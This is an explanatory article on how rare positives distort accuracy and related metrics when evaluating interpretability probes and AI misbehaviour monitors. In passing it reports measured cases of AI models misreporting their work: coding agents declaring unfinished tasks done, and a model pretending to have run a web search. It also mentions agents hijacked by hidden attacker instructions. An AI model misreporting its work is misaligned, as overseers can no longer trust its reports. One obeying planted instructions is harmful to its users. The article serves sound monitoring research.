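# How rare positives distort accuracy in interpretability and AI monitoring evaluations

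## How the base rate sets a detector's accuracy

In machine learning, a detector is a classifier that answers one yes-or-no question about each input. Research on AI systems depends on many detectors. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, train small classifiers called probes to read a property from a model's internal activations. Companies that deploy language models run monitors, which check a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or activations for misuse or misbehaviour. People need to measure how often a detector is right before they rely on it.

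The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. It works badly when the property being detected is rare. If the property appears in one input out of a thousand, a program that always answers "absent" is 99.9% accurate, and a useful detector can easily score lower. Weather forecasters were already arguing about this problem in 1884.

### The four outcomes

A hypothetical test set contains 100,000 transcripts of AI agents at work. In 100 of them, the agent did something bad, such as reporting success on a task it had not finished. These 100 are the positives, the examples that the detector is meant to find, and the other 99,900 are the negatives. The detector either flags each transcript or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. A flagged positive is a true positive (TP), and a flagged negative is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. An unflagged positive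 is a false negative (FN), or miss, and an unflagged negative is a true negative (TN).

Suppose the detector catches 90 of the 100 bad transcripts and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. The counts then form a two-by-two table, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good transcripts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
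| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Every rate in this section is calculated from those cells. The base rate, written π and called prevalence in medicine, is the share of examples that are positive, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of positives that the detector catches, TP / (TP + FN), or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN), or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive, TP / (TP + FP), which is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Accuracy is the share of all examples that it classifies correctly, (TP + TN) / total, or 98.99%.

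Recall depends only on the bad transcripts and the false positive rate only on the good ones, so neither changes with the mix of good and bad, as long as each group contains the same kinds of transcripts. Accuracy and precision depend on both groups, so they change with the mix even if the detector stays the same.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Out of N examples, πN are positive, and the detector gets a fraction of them right equal to its recall. The remaining (1 − π)N are negative, and it gets a fraction of those right equal to one minus its false positive rate. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

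accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate)

For the transcripts, accuracy is 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.0009 + 0.98901, or about 98.99%. The detector was built to catch bad transcripts, but the ones it catches add only 0.09 percentage points to its accuracy. If it had missed all 100 of them, its accuracy would have dropped from 98.99% to 98.90%.

Whoever assembles the test set determines the weights. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives the same weighted average for clinical studies, where the weights depend on how many people with and without the disease the investigators happened to include. The resulting accuracy may not hold in a population with a different prevalence. The detector's accuracy likewise depends on the mix of transcripts. On a test set of 50,000 bad and 50,000 good transcripts, it would catch 45,000 of the bad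 ones and raise 500 false alarms. Its accuracy would fall to 94.5%, while its precision would rise from 8% to about 99%.

A constant predictor that answers "absent" for every input has a recall of zero and a false positive rate of zero, so the identity gives an accuracy of 1 − π. On the 100,000 transcripts, it makes 100 errors and scores 99.9%. The working detector makes 1,009 errors (10 misses and 999 false alarms) and scores 98.99%.

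A detector is more accurate than a constant predictor that never flags anything exactly when its true positives (TP) outnumber its false positives (FP), meaning its precision exceeds one half. The constant predictor gets every positive wrong, so it makes TP + FN errors, where FN is the number of positives the detector misses. The detector makes FP + FN errors. Since FN appears in both totals, the comparison depends only on TP and FP. For a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the break-even base rate is 0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01), or about 1.1%. Below that rate, the constant predictor is more accurate.

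In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, the psychologists Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a clinical test is worth using only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that base rates were "virtually never reported", so readers could not check whether most published tests met this standard.

When most cases are positive, the constant predictor to beat is the one that always answers "present", and precision above one half no longer means much. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a language model judged 660 runs of a customer-service agent, 596 of which had failed, and gave each a failure score from 0 to 100. It scored 640 runs at 100, including all 64 successful ones, and the other 20 at 0. With failure as the positive, the judge's precision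 was 90%, its recall 97% and its accuracy 87%, but its false positive rate was 100%. Always answering "failed" would have given an accuracy of 90%.

### Finley's tornadoes

The oldest well-documented case comes from meteorology, and Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructed it in detail. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually for eight hours at a time. He published the percentage that had come true, and it was over 95%. Pooled over the three months, the counts were:

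| | Tornado forecast | No tornado forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado occurred | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| No tornado occurred | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| Total | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate. G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster could have scored 98.2% without "any study of the meteorological record" by predicting no tornado on all 2,803 occasions.

This result follows from the one-half condition, since Finley's precision was 28%. His monthly figures also fit the condition. In April, 11 of his 25 tornado forecasts came true, and his accuracy was 98.2%, while the constant forecast would have scored 98.5%. In May, 8 of his 10 eight-hour tornado forecasts came true, and his accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for the constant forecast.

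Finley's forecasts were useful even though they were less accurate than a constant forecast of no tornado. A tornado struck on 1.8% of all the occasions he covered and on 28% of those for which he forecast one, about fifteen times as often. That difference would have been useful to people deciding whether to take shelter. The transcript detector is useful in the same way, because a reviewer can find 90 of the 100 bad transcripts by reading the 1,089 it flags instead of all 100,000. Accuracy does not reflect this usefulness because it counts a needless review and a missed disaster as one error each.

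Gilbert and others proposed replacements within months, but their scores for the same table differed widely. Gilbert's measure, which subtracts the hits that random forecasting would produce, gave Finley 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false positive rate from recall and got 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, writing in 1888, thought it was a mistake to average success rates over different kinds of prediction at all, as the accuracy identity does. He wrote that Finley had supplied a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". Choosing among modern alternatives such as F1, AUROC and AUPRC still requires deciding what a single number should reward.

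### Precision and Bayes' rule

Someone who has just received an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be genuine. That probability is the precision, and Bayes' rule gives it as a function of the base rate:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all examples that are true positives, and the denominator adds the share that are false alarms. Equivalently, the odds that a flagged example is positive equal the odds before the flag, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. This ratio is 90 for the transcript detector, so a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 90:999, or roughly 1:11. A flagged transcript is therefore still probably negative, even though a ratio of 90 is strong evidence by most standards.

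Here is the same detector, with recall fixed at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%, at four base rates:

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per true positive | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.01 | 94.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.1 | 98.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 1.1 | 98.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 11.1 | 98.99% | 99.9% |

From the top of the table to the bottom, precision falls sharply while accuracy rises. A team that tested on balanced data and then saw accuracy rise in deployment might mistake this for an improvement in the detector.

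At low base rates, lowering the false positive rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. On the 100,000 transcripts, raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% while recall stays at 90% would increase precision to 47%.

The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a case by specific evidence, such as a positive test, while neglecting how common the condition is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, which is far lower than most people guess.

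Police in Wales had the same problem in 2017, when they used face recognition on crowds in Cardiff during the Champions League final. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software scanned about 170,000 fans and flagged 2,470 as persons of interest. Only 173 of those flags were correct and 2,297 were wrong, a precision of 7%. The article does not include a count of wanted people the software missed. If it missed none, the base rate was 0.1% and the false positive rate was about 1.4%, close to the rates in the invented transcripts. Accuracy would then be 98.6%, lower than the 99.9% for a system that flagged no one.

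### Axelsson and intrusion detection

Axelsson wrote mainly about software that watches computer logs for break-ins, probably the closest earlier counterpart to a monitor on an AI agent. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000 records.

With those assumptions, a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 reaches a precision of 66%. Lowering its recall to 70% only reduces precision to 58%. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which would look excellent in most test reports, reduces precision to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson grouped the day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so at that rate the site's security officer would face around 100 false alarms a day and at most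 two real ones. Citing research on operators in power stations and other plants, he expected people to stop trusting an alarm once half its signals were false, if not sooner. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise attacks. Several of the published detectors he reviewed had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high for his scenario, though the best came close to the required rate.

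He also calculated the probability that no intrusion has occurred when no alarm has sounded. At his base rate, this is close to 1 whatever the recall, even for a detector that catches nothing. A claim that 99.99% of unflagged activity is harmless is therefore about as uninformative as a high accuracy figure, because almost all activity is harmless to begin with.

The weak point in Axelsson's argument is the base rate, which he said he had made up. He called for measurements to replace it. Evaluations of AI monitors have the same problem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, taken from the rate of malicious user queries because there was no figure for how often the models themselves misbehave.

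### Why positives are rare in this field

Concepts, sparse features and misbehaviour are all rare, for different reasons. A concept such as "hooked beak" helps to tell one kind of bird from others only because most birds lack it, and most concepts in a vocabulary broad enough to describe a whole collection of images will be absent from any given image. If each image shows 10 concepts out of 200, the average base rate is 5%. Sparse features are rare by design. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a large number of features, and its designers build or train it so that only a few are active on any input. If 50 out of 50,000 are active, the average feature has a base rate of 0.1%. Misbehaviour is rare because developers train against it and most requests give little occasion for it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release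 by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to grade a sample of ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI. Per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, they found 110.2 with disallowed sexual content, 63.4 with harassment, 35.2 with "calculator hacking" and 3.7 with disallowed self-harm content. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

Coding agents misbehave more often, at least per session. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which covers 8,600 real transcripts, found that agents severely oversold their success, such as by declaring unfinished work done, in 1.8% of sessions. Part of the gap from the ChatGPT figures may come from counting by session, since a session can contain many replies and a single bad one is enough for it to be counted. Axelsson noted the same ambiguity about log records. A base rate needs a specified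 unit, and a detector's false positive rate has to use the same unit.

We can repeat the calculation with these measured rates in place of the invented one, assuming a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate for each kind of misbehaviour. At 1.8%, the rate of overselling, about 62% of the detector's flags would be correct, and its accuracy would be slightly higher than that of the constant predictor, which never flags anything. At the rate of sexual content, 9% of its flags would be correct. At the rate of self-harm content, about one flag in 300 would be correct, and the detector's accuracy would be 99.0%, compared with over 99.99% for the constant predictor.

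## What the alternative metrics measure and where each fails

Most of the metrics that researchers now use instead of accuracy are closely related to the scores that Gilbert and Peirce gave Finley's tornado forecasts. These metrics are easier to interpret if you know what an uninformed detector would score and whether the score changes with the base rate. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, calculated 22 metrics at base rates of 10% and 1% while holding recall and the false positive rate fixed. Eleven stayed the same and eleven changed. Both kinds can mislead when positives are rare, but in different ways.

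### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on the positives and recall on the negatives:

balanced accuracy = (recall + (1 − false positive rate)) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so each class has a weight of one half whatever the base rate. A constant predictor gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so it scores 0.5. A detector that flags at random also scores 0.5 on average. Peirce's score is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the 0.523 he gave Finley corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.76. The language model that judged customer-service runs marked every successful run as a failure and had a balanced accuracy of 0.48, slightly worse than a constant predictor.

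The transcript detector from the previous section has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, so its balanced accuracy is 0.945 at every base rate. Someone who sees only that number can't tell whether nearly all of its flags are correct or most of them are false alarms.

Balanced accuracy weights the two classes equally, so each error on the rarer class counts for more. With 100 bad transcripts and 99,900 good ones, one miss lowers balanced accuracy as much as 999 false alarms do. That weighting may be sensible if a miss is a catastrophe, but it can lead a team that has to read every flagged transcript to choose the wrong detector. A detector with 100% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, slightly above the 0.945 of one with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, but it raises 9,990 false alarms instead of 999. Multiplying the recalls of the two classes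 instead of averaging them gives g-mean², which is zero for any constant predictor and, like balanced accuracy, does not depend on the base rate.

### F1 and intersection over union

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of counts, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so a large number of easy negatives cannot inflate the score. A detector that never fires has an F1 of zero. The transcript detector has an F1 of 0.15 on its original 100,000 transcripts.

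F1 has a trivial baseline of its own, at the opposite extreme. A detector that flags a random share q of all examples has a precision of about π and a recall of about q, which makes its F1 roughly 2πq / (π + q). This grows with q, so the best uninformed strategy is to flag everything. Always answering "present" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A classifier that always answers "positive" has an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced test set, 0.148 at a base rate of 8%, and 0.002 at 0.1%. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore below this trivial score on balanced data but about four times it at 8%. The customer-service judge had an F1 of 0.932, lower than the 0.949 it would have scored by always answering "failed".

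Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, uses the same three counts:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

In image work, intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap between the predicted region and the true region, divided by the total area the two cover. Always answering "present" gives an IoU of π, the fraction of cases that are positive, and never answering "present" gives zero. Meteorologists call the same formula the critical success index. Finley's table gives 28/123, or 0.228. Subtracting the hits expected by chance from both the numerator and the denominator gives Gilbert's 0.216.

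IoU equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two metrics rank detectors identically on any one test set. But their averages over many features can rank methods differently. Suppose one method scores an F1 of 1 on one feature and 0 on another, while a second method scores 0.6 on both. The second method has the higher average F1 (0.6 against 0.5), but the first has the higher average IoU (0.5 against 0.43). This matters for explanations of neurons and sparse features, where researchers usually report an average over many units.

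### The Matthews correlation coefficient

If we write every label and every answer as 1 or 0, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of numbers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TN + FN)(TP + FN)(TN + FP))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and a detector that flags at random gets about zero. The formula gives 0/0 for a detector that always predicts the same class, which software commonly reports as zero. Baygin and colleagues note that swapping the names of the two classes leaves MCC unchanged, whereas F1 depends on which class counts as the positive. The customer-service judge has an F1 of 0.932 but an MCC of −0.06.

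Rearranging the formula shows how the base rate enters. With q as the share of examples the detector flags,

MCC = (recall − false positive rate) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

The first factor is Peirce's score, which does not depend on the base rate. The second factor shrinks when a detector flags far more examples than there are positives. For the transcript detector, the four metrics behave as follows:

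| Base rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 | F1 of always answering "present" | IoU | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.94 | 0.667 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.945 | 0.90 | 0.182 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.945 | 0.62 | 0.020 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.945 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Once false alarms greatly outnumber hits, F1 falls in proportion to the base rate, while MCC falls only in proportion to the square root of the base rate. A further drop in the base rate to 0.01% would cut F1 from 0.15 to 0.02 and MCC from 0.27 to 0.09.

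MCC is reputed to handle imbalance well, but *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that its dependence on a threshold can make it unstable when the imbalance is extreme. In the transcript example, if a stricter threshold lowers recall from 90% to 80% and the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%, MCC rises from 0.27 to 0.60 and F1 from 0.15 to 0.57, while balanced accuracy falls from 0.945 to 0.90. The detector is the same at both thresholds, so comparing two detectors on any of these metrics is partly a comparison of the thresholds their developers chose.

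### AUROC

Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Lowering the threshold from the strictest setting to the most lenient raises both recall and the false positive rate. A plot of recall against the false positive rate along the way is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that dates from wartime radar. The area under it, AUROC, summarises every threshold at once. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative:

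AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

A scorer that assigns random numbers gets 0.5 on average, and one that gives every input the same number gets exactly 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

AUROC compares pairs of one positive and one negative, so it does not depend directly on the proportion of positives. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the exact condition for AUROC to stay the same when the base rate changes: the distribution of scores within each class must not change. Removing negatives at random from a finite test set approximately preserves these distributions.

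Two detectors can have the same AUROC but suit very different uses. Detector A scores half of the positives above every negative and gives the other half the same distribution of scores as the negatives. Its ROC curve starts at a recall of 0.5 with no false positives and rises in a straight line to (1, 1), where the detector flags everything. The area is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Detector B scores half of the negatives below every positive and gives the other half the same distribution of scores as the positives. Its curve rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to a recall of 1 at a 50% false positive rate and then stays flat, so the area is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

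If a team can tolerate false alarms on 1% of the negatives, A catches 50.5% of the positives and B catches 2%. At a base rate of 1%, 100,000 transcripts contain 1,000 bad ones, and A and B each raise 990 false alarms. A catches 505 of the bad transcripts, for a precision of 34%. B catches 20, for a precision of 2%, which is only twice the base rate.

B is the better detector when every positive must be caught, because it can clear half of the negatives without missing a positive, while A has to flag everything. The curves cross at a recall of two thirds and a false positive rate of one third, with A better at stricter thresholds and B better at more lenient ones. Balanced accuracy does not separate them either, since each reaches 0.75 at its best threshold.

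### AUPRC

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds. People usually estimate the area under it, AUPRC, by average precision. They rank the examples by score, go down the list, and at each new threshold k multiply the precision by the increase in recall:

average precision = Σ (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ

If there are no ties, AUPRC is the average of the precision at each positive. A random scorer's precision is about the base rate, π, at every threshold, so its AUPRC is also about π. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) follows the usual convention, under which a scorer that gives every input the same number also has an AUPRC of π. An AUPRC of 0.3 is therefore worse than chance on balanced data and 300 times chance at a base rate of 0.1%.

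AUPRC separates the two detectors clearly at a base rate of 1%, where A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.02. On a balanced test set the gap is much smaller, with A at 0.82 and B at 0.67.

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows that drawing a straight line between two known points on a precision-recall curve usually overstates the area under it, because precision does not change linearly with recall. In its example, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a detector has one known point, at recall 0.02 and precision 1. A straight line from there to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.50, while the correct interpolation gives 0.031. The curve can also be erratic at the strictest thresholds. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives that the starting precision can be anywhere between 0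 and 1, depending on the base rate and on which class has more of the extreme scores.

### The dispute over AUPRC

Many machine learning researchers have treated AUPRC as the right metric for rare positives and AUROC as one that makes performance look too good. They usually cite Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can give "an overly optimistic view" of performance when one class greatly outnumbers the other. Davis and Goadrich argued that when there are very many negatives, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false positive rate but noticeably lowers precision.

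Davis and Goadrich also proved that, on a fixed test set, one detector's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors in opposite orders only when the detectors' curves cross. In their example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the first detector had a lower AUROC than the second (0.813 versus 0.875) but a higher AUPRC (0.514 versus 0.038).

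Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued for the claim in their title using simulated and real data. They simulated two classifiers, each with an AUROC of 0.8. The first performed well among its highest-scored examples, and the second performed poorly there. At a threshold where the second caught 500 of 1,000 positives, it raised 160 false alarms on a balanced set and 1,600 on a set with ten times as many negatives. Its ROC curve was the same on both sets, but its precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

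They then tested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes. On a set of candidates from a roundworm genome, with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, and an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, although its AUROC was only 0.772. An AUPRC of 0.106 is still low, though it is about 13 times the base rate.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the standard advice is wrong. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC the better metric under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim and 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The most frequent wrong citation was Davis and Goadrich, which recommends looking at precision-recall curves for skewed data but never says that the area under them is the better summary.

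Their main argument comes from writing both areas in the same form. Choose a positive at random and set the threshold t at its score. Then, with E standing for the average over positives,

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and P(score > t) is the share of all examples that score above t, which McDermott and colleagues call the firing rate. For detector A, the first formula gives an AUROC of 0.75, because half of the positives have no negatives above them and the other half have, on average, half of the negatives above them, which makes the mean false positive rate 0.25.

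The second formula divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the firing rate, so the false positive rate gets a weight of 1,000 at a threshold that flags 0.1% of examples and a weight of 2 at one that flags half of them. Apart from the fixed factor for the base rate, this weighting is the only difference between the two metrics.

McDermott and colleagues explain the consequence using the smallest possible mistake, a negative ranked immediately above a positive. Swapping the two raises AUROC by 1 / (positives × negatives) regardless of the pair's rank, but the gain in AUPRC depends on it. With 100 positives among 100,000 examples, correcting a mistake at ranks 1 and 2 adds 0.005 to AUPRC. Correcting one at ranks 1,000 and 1,001, with 50 positives above it, adds about 0.0000005.

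Their theorem that correcting a mistake at a higher score always raises AUPRC more than correcting one at a lower score is slightly too strong. Suppose the ten highest-scoring examples are negative, the next twenty are positive, and then another negative ranks just above a positive. Swapping that last pair raises average precision more than twice as much as swapping the examples at ranks 10 and 11. The theorem holds for detectors whose precision falls as the threshold loosens, as it normally does.

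Their second argument is about fairness. If a test set combines two groups with different base rates, most of the high scores will belong to the group with the higher base rate, so improvements in that group raise AUPRC most. They proved that if the scores are perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, and that base rate approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most is almost certainly in the other group.

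In simulations of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC widened the performance gap between the groups, and in one version performance on the group with the lower base rate got worse. Choosing by AUROC improved performance on both groups. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. The bias towards the group with the higher base rate grew with the difference in base rates (rank correlation 0.905), though this is based on only eight combinations of dataset and attribute.

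The same problem could affect an AI monitor. Overselling by coding agents is far more common than disallowed self-harm content in ChatGPT replies. If a developer pooled such data and tuned one monitor to maximise AUPRC, most of the gain could come from detecting overselling, while detection of self-harm content barely improved. Reporting results separately for each kind of misbehaviour would reveal this, whichever metric the developer used.

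These results refute the claim that imbalance alone is a reason to choose AUPRC, but they do not show that AUROC is the better metric for a monitor. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how people will use the model, when misses matter much more than false alarms, or when the model must treat several groups fairly. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms matter more and group fairness is not a concern, as when a laboratory can test only its most promising molecules. A team that can read only a few hundred transcripts a day is in much the same position.

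AUROC also gives mistakes equal weight whether or not they matter to reviewers. At a base rate of 0.1%, any threshold with a false positive rate above 1% gives a precision below 10%, even with perfect recall. Those thresholds cover 99% of the horizontal axis of the ROC plot, and reviewers who know the base rate and have limited time can ignore most of that range. Correcting a mistake there raises AUROC as much as correcting one among the highest-scored examples, but doesn't help the reviewers.

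The disagreement is partly about what the metric is for. Saito and Rehmsmeier worried that a reader would see a high AUROC and expect reliable alarms. McDermott and colleagues were mostly concerned with choosing between models, which only requires that the better model get the higher score.

Sampling noise also matters when choosing between AUROC and AUPRC. In *Resolving power*, Beam (2023) measured how well each metric separates models of similar quality, given random variation in the test set. AUROC usually did better in his simulations, but AUPRC did better when classifiers were strong and positives were rare, as with a good monitor of rare misbehaviour.

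More recent papers still give conflicting advice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) says there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", because AUROC and AUPRC measure different things. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), which compares methods for predicting missing connections in networks, found that rankings by AUROC and AUPRC disagreed substantially on imbalanced test sets, and it recommends AUPRC. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports both and cites McDermott and colleagues as the reason. Reporting both is a reasonable compromise, provided the base rate appears next to the AUPRC.

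### Comparing scores from different test sets

Precision depends on the base rate, and so does every metric built from it. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which the same score distributions produce an AUROC of 0.934 on both a balanced test set and one with 5% positives, while average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463. A reader who saw the two average precision figures in different papers might conclude that one detector was twice as good as the other. The transcript detector's F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.15 for the same reason. *meval* (2025), which describes software for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, advises against comparing average precision or F1 between samples with different base rates.

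Precision measured at one base rate can be far off at another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision on three pools of data. It averaged 0.955 in the two pools with base rates of 100% and 82%, but was 0.183 in the third, where the base rate was 10.5%. Bayes' rule, with the third pool's base rate and recall, predicted 0.177.

Dividing AUPRC by the base rate, which is the AUPRC a random scorer would get, shows how far a model is above chance on one dataset, but it doesn't make different datasets comparable. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports this ratio for medical predictions. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tried subtracting the baseline, dividing by it and rescaling the range. None of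 these removed the effect of the base rate, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of the detector's curve. For example, when the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, detector A's ratio rises from 1.6 to 52, while detector B's rises only from 1.3 to 2.0.

Recomputing precision at a common base rate works better. Bayes' rule gives the precision at any base rate π from the recall and false positive rate at each threshold, and averaging those precisions gives an AUPRC for that π. Abbasi and colleagues did this at base rates from 1% to 10% for detectors of hijacked agents, which are agents that have followed an attacker's instructions hidden in the data they read. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

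AUROC needs no such correction, but it doesn't measure what fraction of alerts are correct. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879. At a 2% attack rate, with a threshold chosen on the training data to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

AUROC comparisons between test sets also require the negatives to be equally hard. Suppose nine trivial negatives are added to the test set for every original one, and detectors A and B both score the new ones below every positive. Each detector's AUROC rises from 0.75 to 0.975. The number of false alarms at any given recall stays the same, so AUPRC doesn't change. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they added low-scoring negatives to real antibody data. They argue that the higher AUROC correctly reflects an easier task. But a monitor can also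 get a high AUROC because its test set is filled with harmless small talk.

Hard negatives have the opposite effect. In the agent data, the detector's precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 when only the proportion of hard negatives changed and the attack rate stayed at 2%. Recomputing precision at a common base rate cannot correct for this, because the false positive rate has changed.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

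If only strict thresholds are usable, an evaluator can measure recall at one of them. Recall at a false positive rate of u is the highest recall among thresholds that stay within that limit:

recall at u = max recall(t), over all thresholds t with FPR(t) ≤ u

Random scoring gets about u on this metric, so the baseline at a 1% limit is 1%. A detector that never fires gets zero. The metric does not change with the base rate if the score distribution within each class stays the same. It also separates detector A (50.5%) from detector B (2%). *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) replaces AUROC with average precision, balanced accuracy and this metric, on the grounds that AUROC averages over false positive rates that may be irrelevant in actual use.

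A related metric, the partial AUROC, measures the area under only the part of the ROC curve with low false positive rates. Richardson and colleagues compared a leading model for predicting where antibodies bind with a simple baseline, and the full AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.87. The gap widened to 0.07 when they used only false positive rates up to 10% and rescaled the area so that random scoring still gave 0.5. The partial AUROC is less intuitive because it no longer gives the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative.

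Both metrics require choosing a limit, and a limit that suits one base rate can be far too loose for another. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate cannot exceed π × recall / (1 − π), where π is the base rate. At 90% recall, the maximum is 1.6% for overselling in coding sessions, 0.1% for disallowed sexual content in ChatGPT replies and 0.003% for disallowed self-harm content. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is therefore informative about overselling, but for self-harm content the 1% limit is about 300 times too high.

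*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting the share of false alarms among the flagged examples instead. It rejects AUROC for such a task because most flagged examples can be false alarms even when the false positive rate is small, and it rejects AUPRC because that metric averages precision over levels of recall without enforcing a minimum precision. Recall at a fixed precision directly measures what the reviewers want to know, but it again changes with the base rate, so evaluators have to report the base rate too.

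## Concept prediction: pooled accuracy and per-concept reporting

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts a label from those concept predictions alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it might predict "black wings" and "hooked beak" before it predicts the species. People can see which concepts led to the label and correct the ones that are wrong. This is only useful if the predictions match the concepts they are named after, so researchers usually report concept accuracy alongside label accuracy. But most concepts are absent from most images, so a model can have high concept accuracy without detecting any of them.

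### How a bottleneck model works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and a simple way to turn almost any neural network into such a model. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training loss that pushes each unit to match human annotations of its concept. The first part of the network, g, turns an image x into concept predictions, and the second part, f, turns those predictions into a label, so the model's output is f(g(x)). Developers can train f on the true concepts, train it on the predictions of an already trained g, or train f and g together.

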